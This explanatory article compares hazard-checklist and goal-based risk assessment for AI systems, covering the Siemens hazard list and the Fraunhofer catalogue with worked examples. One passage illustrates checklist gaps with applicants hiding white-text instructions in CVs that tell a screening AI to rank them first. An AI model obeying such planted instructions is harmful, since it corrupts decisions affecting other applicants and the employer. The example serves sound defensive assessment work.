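# Complete hazard lists and goal-based assessment for AI systems

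## What are hazard checklists and goal-based assessments?

Hazard checklists and goal-based assessments are two ways to examine what harm an AI system could do and decide whether its developers have done enough to address it. An assessor with a checklist works through a fixed list of things that can go wrong. In a goal-based assessment, the assessor first decides what the particular system has to achieve, then asks for evidence that it does. Engineers in other industries argued over the two approaches long before anyone applied them to AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from those industries.

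Suppose a company builds a system that reads job applications and picks the candidates a recruiter should interview. The system learned to do this from several years of the company's hiring decisions.

The checklist assessor uses a form written before this system existed. Its rows cover items such as biased training data, wrong labels, privacy, and data that drifts away from what the system learned on. She checks the developer's records for each item and marks it present, absent or not applicable, finishing when every row is filled in. Most past hires were men, so she marks bias as present and notes what the developer has done about it.

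The goal-based assessor begins by asking the company what the system must get right, and for whom. Suppose they agree that it must not reject qualified women more often than qualified men. They then set a measurable limit: among applicants whom experienced recruiters judge to be qualified, the rejection rates for men and women may differ by at most two percentage points. The developer has to show that the system stays within this limit on applications it has never seen, and explain why those applications are a fair guide to next year's. The developer can choose how to meet the limit, for example by using new training data, a different model, or a recruiter who rereads every rejection.

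The two assessors may well reach the same verdict, but they are likely to miss different things. She will probably overlook a hazard that isn't on her form, while he will probably overlook a harm that no goal covers, such as the rejection of applicants who spent two years out of work through illness.

### The terms

The basic definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A mitigation, which the guide calls a "risk reduction measure", is anything that eliminates a hazard or lowers a risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. In the hiring example, the lopsided record of past hires is the hazard. The risk depends on how often that record leads the system to reject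 a qualified woman and how much the rejection harms her. Rebalancing the training data is a mitigation, and the chance of wrongful rejection that remains is the residual risk.

The ISO/IEC definitions do not fit AI perfectly. They limit harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment, and a woman who loses a fair chance at a job has not obviously suffered any of these. People who work on AI use "harm" more broadly, to include unfair treatment and loss of privacy. They also apply "hazard" to earlier causes. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method developed largely at the engineering company Siemens, defines AI hazards as the underlying reasons why a system fails to maintain its intended function. It counts equal treatment of men and women as part of the intended function of a CV-screening tool. By that definition,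 unrepresentative training data is a hazard even before it harms anyone.

A hazard list is a written set of hazards meant for use on many systems. It becomes a checklist when an assessor has to mark each item as present, absent or not applicable. A metric is a defined measurement of a system, such as its error rate on a stated set of inputs. A criterion is the test of whether a system meets a goal. It consists of a metric with a threshold or, when the goal can't be measured, a qualitative judgment. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its goals in a stated context. When the goal is safety, engineers call it a safety case.

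### A rail at the edge of a cliff

The two assessors rely on different kinds of rule, and the standard illustration is a cliff. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) compares two rules for the person responsible for the cliff. A prescriptive rule fixes the mitigation by requiring that person to install a rail one metre high at the edge. A goal-based rule requires them to prevent people from falling over the edge, which fixes the outcome but leaves the mitigation open.

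An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure, but a toddler can still crawl under it. The goal covers that danger too, but if a landowner plants a thick hedge or closes the path, an inspector can't simply measure whether the goal has been met. Somebody has to argue that it has, and somebody else has to judge the argument.

Penny and colleagues, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and the safety firm Adelard, raised several complaints about prescriptive rules for air traffic services software. A company that carries out the required actions has done its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on the regulator who wrote the rule. Prescriptive rules are based on past experience, which may be a poor or even dangerous guide in an industry that keeps innovating. They also fix best practice as it was when they were written, and may eventually prevent a company from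 adopting anything better. These complaints carry more weight when technology changes quickly, as AI does.

Penny and colleagues acknowledge that goal-based rules are harder for contractors to meet. "Documenting how hard people have tried to develop a system" is no longer enough, and a contractor must produce evidence about how the system behaves. Some of that evidence is direct, such as the measured rejection rates in the hiring example. Some is backing evidence, which supports trust in the direct evidence, such as a check that the recruiters who judged the test applications were competent and did not know the applicants' sex. When the paper was written, parts of the British defence sector had worked with goal-based standards for several years, but some contractors still struggled to write a reasonable argument. Safety expertise was scarce, and companies often called in their safety staff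 after the design was finished and expected them to justify it. Sometimes the evidence did not exist because nobody had recorded how long a component had been running when it failed.

A hazard checklist differs slightly from a prescriptive rule, though people often treat them as the same. An assessor who reaches the row for biased data has to look for that hazard but can choose how to mitigate it. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996), a lecture by the judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, distinguishes law that is "prescriptive in process", which lays down how an employer should identify hazards and assess risks, from law that is "prescriptive in outcome", which specifies the precautions themselves. A hazard checklist belongs with the first kind and the one-metre rail with the second.

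Assessments often combine the two approaches. Penny and colleagues point out that auditors can derive questionnaires from a goal-based regulation, producing a checklist of goals. The Siemens method starts with a hazard list, then moves on to metrics and thresholds. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, contains a catalogue that starts with risks and objectives, then moves to criteria and only then to mitigations.

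### Where the two approaches come from

The machinery sector has long used hazard lists. Schnitzer and colleagues took as their model Annex I of the EU's Machinery Directive, which they describe as a hazard list for a whole sector. Similarly, an annex to ISO's general machinery standard, ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010), contains tables of hazards to help designers identify their own. ISO offers these as examples and does not claim they are exhaustive. They are still useful, presumably because crushing, cutting, heat and electric shock recur across machines.

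The history of goal-setting is best documented in Britain, where it grew out of frustration with rules written in response to individual accidents. Cullen gives the example of Hartley Colliery, where the beam of a pumping engine broke in 1862 and blocked the mine's only shaft, suffocating 204 miners. Two years later Parliament required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. The rule was reasonable, but a century of legislating this way produced a large body of law, and in May 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review it.

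The committee's report came out on 19 July 1972, according to Hansard (1972), the record of debates in Parliament. The committee counted nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of detailed rules beneath them, according to the report's text, which Payne (2018) gave to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*. One set, from 1921, covered a lead-making process that was no longer used. The more damaging finding was that factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966 and recorded 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 involved a clear breach of a regulation. The inspectors did not think more regulations would have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. The committee recommended that regulations should, wherever practicable, state objectives, and that the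 methods should be set out separately in a form officials could easily revise.

The same report also contains evidence in favour of prescriptive rules. After the Power Presses Regulations of 1965, reported accidents at the machines they covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee could not prove that the regulations caused the fall, but it thought the figures hard to dispute. It was comparing binding regulations with voluntary codes, so the evidence bears only indirectly on prescription. Still, these rules covered one type of machine with a familiar and severe injury, usually amputation, which is where one would expect specific rules to do well. The committee was also not neutral. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), a history of the inquiry, concludes that ministers already knew in some detail which approach they wanted when they appointed it. The Health and Safety at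 Work Act followed in 1974.

The law went further after disasters at chemical plants in Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976. British regulations of 1984 required manufacturers that used certain dangerous substances to prepare a safety case, showing that they had identified the major hazards and controlled them. Cullen's explanation is that major accidents often need several things to go wrong at once, so the same accident is unlikely to happen again in exactly the same way, and a rule that would have prevented the last one may do little to prevent the next.

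On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, killing 167 men. The government published the report of Cullen's inquiry on 12 November 1990. The energy secretary told Parliament that day that its 106 recommendations included a safety case for every offshore installation and new regulations that would mainly set goals but keep some detailed rules (Hansard, 1990). The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's worry that, under the old regulations, compliance could take precedence over safety in the wider sense. The Safety Case Regulations took effect on 31 May 1993.

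The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. However, the regulator was judging its own regime, and the finding rested on risk estimates from a limited number of safety cases. An outside team surveyed 21 companies for the same evaluation; nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others credited Cullen's report. Managers liked the idea of the safety case but complained about the paperwork. Charles Woolfson, writing in Times Higher Education, was more critical, arguing that the oil industry used talk of "modern goal-setting" to resist any regulation with specific targets and to keep wide discretion for itself. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether there was an empirical basis for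 preferring either kind of regulation and reached no definitive conclusion. The British experience explains why regulators turned to goals, but it is weak evidence that goals make people safer.

### Three meanings of "complete"

Cullen objected to very specific rules partly because they cannot cover every contingency, and so are incomplete. Calling a hazard list "complete" may mean that it names every hazard, that it names every mitigation anyone could need, or only that an assessor has checked every item on it.

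Whether a list names every hazard depends on what hazards exist, so filling in a form carefully cannot establish that the list is complete. Schnitzer and colleagues hold that risk management must address all sources of risk, and they want a list that would serve any AI application, though they call their own version an initial one. ISO/IEC are more modest. They write that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, whereas it means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. A product can be safe in this sense and still contain a hazard that nobody has recognised.

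A complete list of hazards does not provide a complete list of mitigations. Everyone can name the one hazard at a cliff, but nobody could list in advance every workable way of keeping people from the edge. Mitigations for AI vary even more. Poretschkin and colleagues observe that the right quality criteria depend heavily on what the system is used for, so a system that analyses job applications needs a different evaluation from one that inspects car bodies. They also observe that the possible mitigations depend on the technology inside the system.

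A completed checklist shows only that the assessor checked every item on it, which is the easiest kind of completeness to achieve and prove. For example, job applicants might learn to hide instructions in their CVs, in white text on a white page, telling the screening system to rank them first. If the checklist has no row for this, the assessor can fill in every row honestly and the system will still be vulnerable. An assurance case can fail in the same way if the developer supports every claim with good evidence but leaves out an important goal.

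### What developers and auditors need

Developers need to learn about hazards early. If the team building the hiring system notices the shortage of women in the data while collecting it, fixing the problem may take a few weeks. If the company notices after a year of use, it has to rebuild the system and answer to the people it rejected. For this reason Schnitzer and colleagues run their process alongside development, at every stage of the system's life. A team can use a hazard list to look for problems before there is a working system to measure. Developers also need some idea of what to do next and when to stop. They can get this from a limit of two percentage points, provided the limit is sensible, but not from the entry "biased data" on a list.

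ISO/IEC also ask the drafters of a standard to choose who assesses the risks. Either the drafting committee assesses specific, known hazards on everyone's behalf, or each manufacturer assesses the hazards it identifies. A small firm with no safety specialist has good reason to want the committee's assessment, but the committee may never have considered a new kind of product.

Auditors come later and did not build the system, so they need claims they can verify from records and tests, and a method that would lead a colleague examining the same system to the same verdict. Cullen grants that specific rules help here, because the people bound by them know what to do, and inspectors can detect breaches more easily and with less risk of inconsistency. Goals can be precise too. Penny and colleagues give the example of an assessor who asks for evidence that an air traffic display updates within a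 set number of seconds, and two auditors should agree on whether it does. They could more easily disagree about whether last year's job applicants are a fair guide to next year's, which is a matter of judgment however good the test results are. A checklist can spare auditors some of these disagreements, but their agreement is worth less when they all use the same checklist, because they will all pass a system whose one serious hazard is not on it.

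## How does an assessment that starts from a hazard list work?

The hazard list from Siemens is the first part of a longer procedure called AI Hazard Management, which Schnitzer and colleagues developed with the Technical University of Munich. The procedure is a good example because it runs from the list to a decision about whether a risk is tolerable, and because they applied part of it to a real industrial system.

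### Why one list for every system

A single failure of an AI system can have several causes, which arise at different times and need different remedies. A team that suspects only one cause won't find the others. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of pedestrian-recognition software in driverless cars, where standard models detect light-skinned pedestrians better than dark-skinned ones. The people who collected or prepared the training images may have included too few dark-skinned pedestrians. The model's developers may also have chosen a loss function (the formula that scores errors during training) that ignores differences between groups.

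Engineers in other fields search for causes in several ways. In a failure mode and effect analysis, they ask how the system could fail. In a preliminary hazard analysis, they begin with a list of hazards already associated with that type of design. Schnitzer and colleagues took the second approach. Following the Machinery Directive, they wanted a list of hazards "that may occur in any scenario", from which each team would pick the relevant ones. They found standards bodies' existing guidance on AI risk too abstract to apply. Safety cases were more concrete but left out legal, economic and reputational risks.

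The analogy with machinery is loose, because AI systems don't have a small set of injuries in common as machines do. They mostly share the way people build them, which is to collect and label data, train a model, test it and put it to use. A list of things that go wrong in that process should transfer well between systems built in the same way, and less well to systems built differently.

### The 24 hazards and how they are sorted

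The list has 24 entries, drawn from earlier work on safety, ethics, security and software testing. Six of them illustrate the range.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | Stage | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the operational design domain | Nobody has properly described the conditions in which the system will work | Every stage except modelling | Procedural | Application |
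| Incorrect data labels | The model learns from wrong answers | Data collection and preparation | Technical | System |
| Inappropriate data splitting | Developers train the model on data meant only for the final test | Data collection and preparation | Procedural | System |
| Discriminative data bias | Flaws in the data put some groups of people at a disadvantage | Data collection and preparation | Socio-technical | System |
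| Over- and underfitting | The model follows its training data too closely or not closely enough | Modelling | Technical | System |
| Operational data issues | Data in real use differ from the data in the test | Evaluation and deployment | Technical | Application |

The last three columns are the axes of the classification. A team uses the life-cycle stage to know when to look for a hazard. The five stages are scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and maintenance.

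The team uses a hazard's mode to decide how to assess and treat it. Technical hazards, such as overfitting, have metrics and remedies that a computer can often apply automatically. Socio-technical hazards, such as discrimination, also have metrics, but people have to decide which one fits the values at stake. Procedural hazards are mistakes in how people work, and no metric captures them well. Eleven entries are technical, three are socio-technical and ten are procedural, so by the list's own classification, more than half require human judgment.

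A hazard's level shows who should address it. A system-level hazard lies in the software, so addressing it is mainly the AI developer's job. An application-level hazard also involves the hardware or the surroundings, so it needs a wider group that includes experts in the field where the system will be used.

### From the list to a decision

The team goes through the same steps at every stage of the life cycle. It first narrows the list to the hazards for that stage, which leaves 11 of the 24 at the data stage and nine at the modelling stage. Data scientists and domain experts then remove the hazards that don't apply to their system. They have to record a reason for every hazard they keep or drop, so that an auditor can later dispute the choice.

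This second filter is only as good as the team's understanding of the system. In *EAM Diagrams*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner call a systematic description of the system a prerequisite for any effective risk assessment. They propose diagrams at three levels, which cover the system's environment, its inner workings and how its models learn.

For each hazard that remains, the team chooses a metric and an acceptance criterion, usually a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. A medical system that overlooks a disease may do far more harm than a recruitment system that overlooks a good candidate, so an error rate that is acceptable in recruitment could be unacceptable in medicine. For a procedural hazard, the people responsible write down what they did and why, and a second person judges whether their account is correct and makes sense.

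If a hazard fails its criterion, the team applies a mitigation and assesses the hazard again. It also has to check that the mitigation hasn't made something else worse. The cycle ends when the system meets every criterion or the team concludes that it can't. In the second case, the developer must be warned and additional safeguards put in place. The team documents each step, including the unsuccessful ones.

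### The power-grid fault detector

Schnitzer and colleagues tried the procedure on a system that detects high-impedance ground faults in power grids. In such a fault, current leaks into the ground through something that conducts poorly. Even specialists find this current hard to identify, but it can start a wildfire. The detector is a deep neural network that classifies measurements of voltage and current over time as fault or no fault. When it finds a fault, it alerts a human operator, who decides what to do.

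The team removed *discriminative data bias* at the filtering step and recorded its reason: the developers had used only voltage and current data, which contain nothing about people. That reason is plausible but not conclusive. In discussing another hazard, Schnitzer and colleagues point out that grids differ in climate and that the detector may not work equally well everywhere. If it worked worse in one region, people there would be less protected from fire, even though the system used no personal data. Because the team wrote its reason down, an auditor can at least question it.

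*Lack of robustness* stayed on the list, but in a narrower form. The team thought an attacker was extremely unlikely to feed the detector manipulated signals, so it concentrated on noisy measurements. Data scientists and domain experts would create a disturbed version of the data, mostly by simulation, and compare the detector's performance on the disturbed and the original data. The criterion is the largest drop in performance they are willing to tolerate. Suppose the detector finds 96 of 100 faults in clean data and 90 in noisy data. They have to decide whether that drop is too large by considering the risk of fires and false alarms, because the hazard list doesn't set a limit. If it is too large, the team retrains the model with disturbed data included and measures again. It also repeats the test of overall performance, because training for robustness can make a model less accurate.

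The team had no number it could use to assess the hazard *Inappropriate degree of transparency to end users*. The operator can't see how a neural network reaches its result, yet acting on that result might mean shutting down part of the grid. The team considered who the operators were and what they already knew, and chose a dashboard that shows each alarm with the measurements it is based on.

*Data drift*, a change over time in the data a system receives, was relevant because a detector trained on one grid might be installed in another with different temperatures and humidity. The remedies were to retrain the model for each new location and to regularly compare incoming data with the training data. This example also shows a weakness in the filter. The list places data drift only in the monitoring stage, but the case study recommends preparing for foreseeable changes during development. A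 team that filtered strictly by stage would not consider the hazard until the detector was already in use.

### What the case study can't prove

Nobody used the procedure while building the detector. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated its use by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours, and they present four of the 24 hazards. They give no value for the tolerable drop in performance. They describe retraining as the step that would follow if the detector failed the test, but give no measurements from before or after it. A real assessment would take more work than the four hours of interviews, because someone would also have to build the disturbed data set and run the tests.

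Schnitzer and colleagues conclude from this case that the framework is effective. The case does show that people who know a system can answer the questions the procedure raises, and that the answers lead to sensible engineering steps. It doesn't show that the detector became safer or that the team found more hazards than it would have found without a list. It also can't test the list's coverage, because the researchers built the list around the requirements of this same power-grid project, so it would be expected to fit.

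### Where the search for hazards starts

Once the team is debating how large a drop in performance is tolerable, it is doing much the same work as an assessor who started from goals. The team looked at robustness because the list had a row for "lack of robustness", but it had to work out which disturbances mattered, how to measure their effect and how much was too much. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards bodies, divides the work similarly. It puts its examples of hazards in an annex that is for information only, and it requires each provider to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the levels itself.

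Both approaches need metrics and thresholds, but they differ in where the search for hazards starts. The Siemens team starts from causes that have already led to trouble in other systems, while a goal-based assessor starts from what this system has to achieve. In the Siemens procedure, a hazard gets a metric only if it is on the list and passes both filters. If the team drops a hazard for a bad reason, nobody tests it, however careful the later steps are.

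Even so, the procedure requires more evidence than most assessments in use when it appeared. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 16 frameworks that governments, companies and other organisations had published by November 2022. Three gave only general guidance. The other 13 used some form of questionnaire, which people involved with the system filled in. They found that the frameworks relied mainly on the assessors' subjective answers, which may reflect their biases, beliefs and experience. Xia and colleagues called for objective tools to support the answers.

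Many of the frameworks also offered little help once an assessor had found a problem. Only five of the 16 frameworks specified mitigations, and four didn't cover mitigation at all. Just two covered the risks that remain after a mitigation or that the mitigation creates, and one of those offered little more than the question "Are there any residual risks?", which an assessor can answer "no" without measuring anything.

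Xia and colleagues studied the frameworks' documents without observing anyone use them, so they didn't measure how much subjective answers mislead assessors. They also left out academic proposals, and the frameworks may have changed since. But their finding helps identify the useful parts of the Siemens procedure. The procedure replaces the developer's opinion that the system is robust with a measured result for technical hazards, and requires a second person to agree for procedural ones. The team still uses its own judgment to drop a hazard as irrelevant, and the only safeguard is a written reason.

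### How the list has changed since 2023

Schnitzer and colleagues said that their list mainly covered hazards of deep neural networks, and they expected to find more hazards as they studied more systems. They had also not yet matched the hazards to specific methods for measuring and treating them.

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) reuse the hazard list for a driverless regional train and call its entries "AI safety concerns". They break each relevant concern into smaller goals and give each goal a requirement that is either met or not met. Their example is the component that marks the railway track in camera images. Under "incorrect data labels", one requirement is to test whether the people labelling the images know the labelling guidelines, since one person might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed.

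Other requirements are numerical. Real images of rare situations are scarce, so developers may train and test the component on artificial images, and then need to know whether the results also hold for real ones. One requirement is |P(real) − P(artificial)| ≤ ε, where P is the component's performance on each set of images and ε is a limit the team sets beforehand. Performance is the area marked as track in both the model's output and the correct label, divided by the area marked as track in at least one of them. A small difference in average performance could still result from the particular images used, so a second requirement compares how the network's internal units respond to the two kinds of image.

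This version combines a list at the top with goals underneath, and it has the limits of both. Schnitzer and colleagues let each project set ε and the other thresholds. To test robustness, they take conditions such as bad weather, dust on the lens and poor light from the description of where the train will run. They admit that it is difficult to claim such a set is complete, so they add a search for unknown conditions that make the component fail. They also say that dealing with every concern on the list would not yield an estimate of how likely the train is to cause harm.

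Generative AI, which produces text, images or video, needed more than better methods for the hazards already listed. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to these systems for industry and public authorities, lists 28 risks: nine from proper use, seven from misuse and 12 from attacks. Of the 24 hazards in the Siemens list, only data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data, is defined as an attack. Siemens has since developed a separate risk management process for generative AI and was introducing it across the company in 2025, according to ESWC's *Keynotes Announcement*, which previews a conference talk by Sonja Zillner, who co-created the 2023 list.

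The group's newest list comes instead from the EU's AI Act. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split the part of the Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems into 87 separate requirements. Four raters judged which of these concerned a risk source specific to AI. They identified 27, while the other 60 concerned processes or documents. Two researchers then derived 40 risk sources from the raters' notes, which also covered some borderline requirements. The raters agreed least on what counts as AI-specific, and all four were AI specialists from the same institution, so lawyers might have produced a different list.

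The 2026 list contains some hazards that the power-grid team could have used, such as automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The grid detector depends on an operator to judge its alarms, but the 2023 list has no entry for an operator who trusts them too readily. However, the legal requirements don't explicitly address changes in the data after training, which the 2023 list covers under data drift. Schnitzer and colleagues describe the 40 entries as a minimum and a starting point, advise against using them as a compliance checklist, and leave a systematic comparison with their 2023 list to future work.

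## How does an assessment that starts from goals work?

The Fraunhofer catalogue starts from one particular system and the damage it could do. The developer sets goals for the system before choosing any mitigations. Fraunhofer IAIS published the catalogue in German in 2021 and in English in 2023. According to the institute's web page, *AI Assessment Catalog*, general guidelines on AI were often abstract and contained hardly any concrete requirements for companies. The catalogue is meant to help developers turn such guidelines into criteria for their own application, and to help auditors examine the result.

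The team first works down from the system's purpose to its risks, then to objectives, and finally to criteria. It then works back up, using mitigations and test results to argue that the system meets the criteria, first for one kind of risk and eventually for the whole system. An auditor can judge the developer's documents or run independent tests. Poretschkin and colleagues say that independent tests give the assessment a higher level of assurance.

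### The AI profile

When an outside body carries out the assessment, the developer first writes a short description called the AI profile. It covers what problem the system solves, what data goes in and comes out, where the system will operate, how much people supervise it, and where it should not be used. The developer also names the type of model and says whether it keeps learning during use.

The assessor then has to decide where the system ends. Poretschkin and colleagues use the term "AI component" for the trained model plus the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The "embedding" is the ordinary software and hardware around it, such as data storage, user interfaces and monitoring. Together they make up the AI application, which the assessor judges. In a driverless car that detects pedestrians, the software that checks the detections for consistency belongs to the application,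 but the software that plans the route does not. Including the embedding makes sense because a model with a known weakness can still be safe if the embedding catches its errors.

### Six dimensions and three ratings

The catalogue covers six dimensions of trustworthiness, which Poretschkin and colleagues divide into 19 risk areas. Few systems need to be assessed in all 19. For each dimension, the team first rates the need for protection as low, medium or high, depending on how much damage a failure could do. The examples below are from the catalogue.

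| Dimension | What it covers | Example rated high | Example rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Unjustified disadvantage for people or groups | Granting visas | Predicting machine failures |
| Autonomy and control | Division of tasks between people and the system | A driverless vehicle that carries people | Identifying plants |
| Transparency | Whether users and experts can understand the results | A medical diagnosis that nobody can trace | Face recognition that controls access |
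| Reliability | Correct results, including on disturbed inputs | Detecting pedestrians for a driverless car | Not permitted |
| Safety and security | Accidents after a malfunction, and attacks | Detecting people and objects for a driverless car | Composing music |
| Data protection | Personal data and business secrets | Processing patient files | Forecasting markets from public data |

If a dimension gets a low rating, the team justifies the rating in writing and normally skips the dimension. If the rating is medium or high, the team has to work through every risk area in the dimension.

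Reliability can never be rated low. A low rating would mean that wrong outputs do little or no harm, and Poretschkin and colleagues argue that a system producing random outputs could then do the job equally well. They add that a system needs a minimum level of functionality before the other dimensions can be assessed meaningfully. In the hiring example, a program that picked candidates by lottery would reject qualified men and women at the same rate, so it would meet the fairness criterion but be useless to the company.

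The ratings save a lot of work, but a wrong one removes a whole dimension from the assessment. One of the catalogue's own examples is doubtful. It lists personalised advertising among the applications with a low need for fairness, which may be right for shoe adverts. But if the same technology showed well-paid jobs mainly to men, a team that had followed the example would never have looked for the problem. The written justification lets an auditor object to a rating, much as the written reasons do in the Siemens procedure.

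### Down: from risks to criteria

In each risk area, the team works out what could go wrong in this application and how much damage it would do. Poretschkin and colleagues list typical risks for each area but say that the list isn't exhaustive and that developers and assessors still have to look for others.

The team then writes objectives, which state the circumstances in which the residual risk would be acceptable, and turns them into criteria. It has to justify each metric and target range it chooses.

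For fairness, the team first identifies the groups that the system might disadvantage. It then decides which differences in treatment are justified. For example, an insurer may have good reason to charge by age, but charging men and women different premiums for car insurance is undesirable. The team chooses a formal definition of fairness only after these two steps. The catalogue lists 19 such definitions, and the limit in the hiring example corresponds to one called equal opportunity. The limit is |FNR(women) − FNR(men)| ≤ 0.02, where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants in a group whom the system rejects.

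Poretschkin and colleagues set no universal thresholds because they want the catalogue to work for every kind of AI application. A single minimum would be too low for some applications and too restrictive for others. A medical letter, for example, needs a better translation than a social media post. The developer therefore proposes the standard by which the system will be judged. A developer who wants an easy pass can propose a lenient threshold, and the assessor has to notice that the justification is weak.

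### Up: from mitigations to a verdict

The second phase begins with the mitigations, which the catalogue groups by whether they apply to the data, the AI component, the embedding, or the system in operation. To reduce unfairness, for example, a team might reweight the training data, change the loss function, correct the model's outputs, and monitor decisions once the system is in use. For each mitigation, the catalogue specifies what kind of evidence the team should provide, which may be documentation, a test report, a process description, or a combination of these.

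Nobody has to use every mitigation in the catalogue. Poretschkin and colleagues write that using them all would usually be neither feasible nor proportionate, and they allow mitigations that the catalogue doesn't mention. The assessment depends on whether the chosen mitigations are enough when taken together.

For each risk area, the team then argues that the system meets the criteria. It must record any criterion the system misses or only partly meets, but a miss does not automatically mean failure. At the next level, the team rates the residual risks in each dimension together as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.

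Finally, the team checks for conflicts between the dimensions, because improving one can worsen another. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a system that assesses creditworthiness. More information about each customer usually makes the predictions more accurate, but collecting it conflicts with the aim of collecting little data. The most accurate model may be one that experts can't interpret. Giving bank staff more ways to intervene may also make the system easier to attack. Somebody in the organisation needs the authority to confirm how it has balanced these aims and to take responsibility for the remaining risks.

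The verdict follows fairly strict rules. The application cannot pass if any dimension rated medium or high has an unacceptable residual risk, and it always passes if the residual risks in all these dimensions are negligible. In other cases, it can pass only if the team plausibly shows that conflicts between aims make the remaining risks unavoidable.

That middle rule fits poorly with the rest of the procedure. The objectives describe an *acceptable* residual risk, yet a system can achieve every objective and still fail if the risk is more than negligible and no conflict makes it unavoidable. Read literally, the rule doesn't let a company leave such a risk in place just because removing it would be expensive. A team under pressure would have an obvious reason to call the risk negligible instead of removing it.

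### A worked example: inspecting car bodies

Poretschkin and colleagues mention image recognition for checking car bodies but don't work through the case. The example below applies their chapter on robustness to it. That chapter deals with disturbed inputs that the system should still process correctly. All figures in the example are illustrative.

Suppose a factory photographs every painted car body, and a neural network looks for dents, scratches and runs in the paint. Workers re-examine the bodies it flags, and the rest go on to assembly. The factory paints 1,000 bodies a day, of which about 20 have a defect. The team rates reliability as medium, because a missed scratch leads to repairs and complaints but doesn't injure anyone. If the cameras also checked the welds that hold the car together in a crash, the rating would be high. Fairness is rated low, but data protection may rate higher,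 since photographs of an unreleased model are a business secret.

**Risks and objective.** The catalogue lists several disturbances to consider, including sensor noise, delayed data, objects out of position, changes in the surroundings, and inputs manipulated to deceive the model. The team gives little weight to manipulation because outsiders can't reach the cameras. It's more worried about the lamps, which dim with age, making defects on dark paint harder to see. The factory decides it can tolerate missing one faulty body a day, so the objective is to miss no more than that whenever the lighting is within the range the system should handle.

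The team has to set a boundary on how much disturbance the system should cope with, and chooses a range from 70% to 130% of normal brightness. Nobody expects a correct result outside that range. Recognising such images and handing them to a person belongs to a separate risk area.

The first metric is the share of defective bodies that the system flags. The system may miss at most one in 20, so the threshold is 95%. It could reach that threshold by flagging everything, so the team also limits false alarms. Workers can re-examine 50 bodies a day, and about 20 of those will be faulty. That leaves room for about 30 false alarms among the day's 980 sound bodies, or about 3%.

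**Coverage.** The test images must also cover the range. The simplest check in the catalogue is to divide the range into a grid and see whether every cell contains data. With six bands of brightness and five paint colours, the grid has 30 cells. The team wants images of 200 different defective bodies in each cell, or 6,000 images in total. At 20 defective bodies a day, collecting them would take 300 working days, so the team makes most of the images by brightening or darkening existing photographs.

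In the first test, the system flags 97% of the defective bodies in each of 29 cells. In the remaining cell, black bodies in the dimmest light, it flags only 172 of 200, or 86%. The average over all the cells is 96.6%, so a team that applied its threshold to the average would have passed the system.

The team adds more photographs of black bodies to the training data and randomly varies the brightness during training. In a second test, the system flags 191 of 200 in the weak cell, or 95.5%. False alarms rise from 2% to 2.8%, still within the limit.

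This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the team used darkened photographs for both training and testing. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a model can become too closely fitted to the kind of disturbance it was trained on. For example, a model trained on images rotated by 90 degrees may still fail on images rotated by 45 degrees. The catalogue therefore also requires tests of the complete application under real conditions.

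To test the system on the production line, the team turns the lamps down to 70% and sends through 60 black bodies with known defects. The system flags only 53, or 88%, because real dim light also changes the reflections on the paint. Instead of retraining the model again, the team narrows the brightness range in which the system operates. It installs a light meter and sends every body to manual inspection when brightness falls below 80%. At 80%, the system flags 58 of the 60, or 97%. The team also sets up an alert for sudden drops in the share of flagged bodies during operation.

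The team can now argue that between 80% and 130% of normal brightness, the system finds at least 95% of defects for every paint colour, so it misses no more than one faulty body a day on average. People inspect the bodies when brightness is below 80%. The evidence is a set of 5,000 mostly artificial images covering the 25 remaining cells, and a smaller test on the line.

An assessor could still object that 60 bodies is a small sample, since two more misses would have put the result below the threshold. He could also ask why the team tested only black bodies on the line, or whether it should have tested the brightest light there too. The team has written down each step from the tolerable number of faulty cars to the threshold, so he can object to a particular step.

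The team must then rate the remaining risk. If it rates the risk negligible, this risk area won't prevent a positive verdict. If it rates the risk non-negligible but acceptable, it must identify a conflict with another aim, and the price of better lamps doesn't seem to be such a conflict.

### The lists inside the method

Although the assessment starts from goals, the catalogue contains many lists. They include grounds of discrimination from German equal treatment law, performance metrics for different tasks, examples of disturbances, and techniques for making a model more robust. In the car-body example, the team might never have thought about objects out of position if the catalogue hadn't mentioned them.

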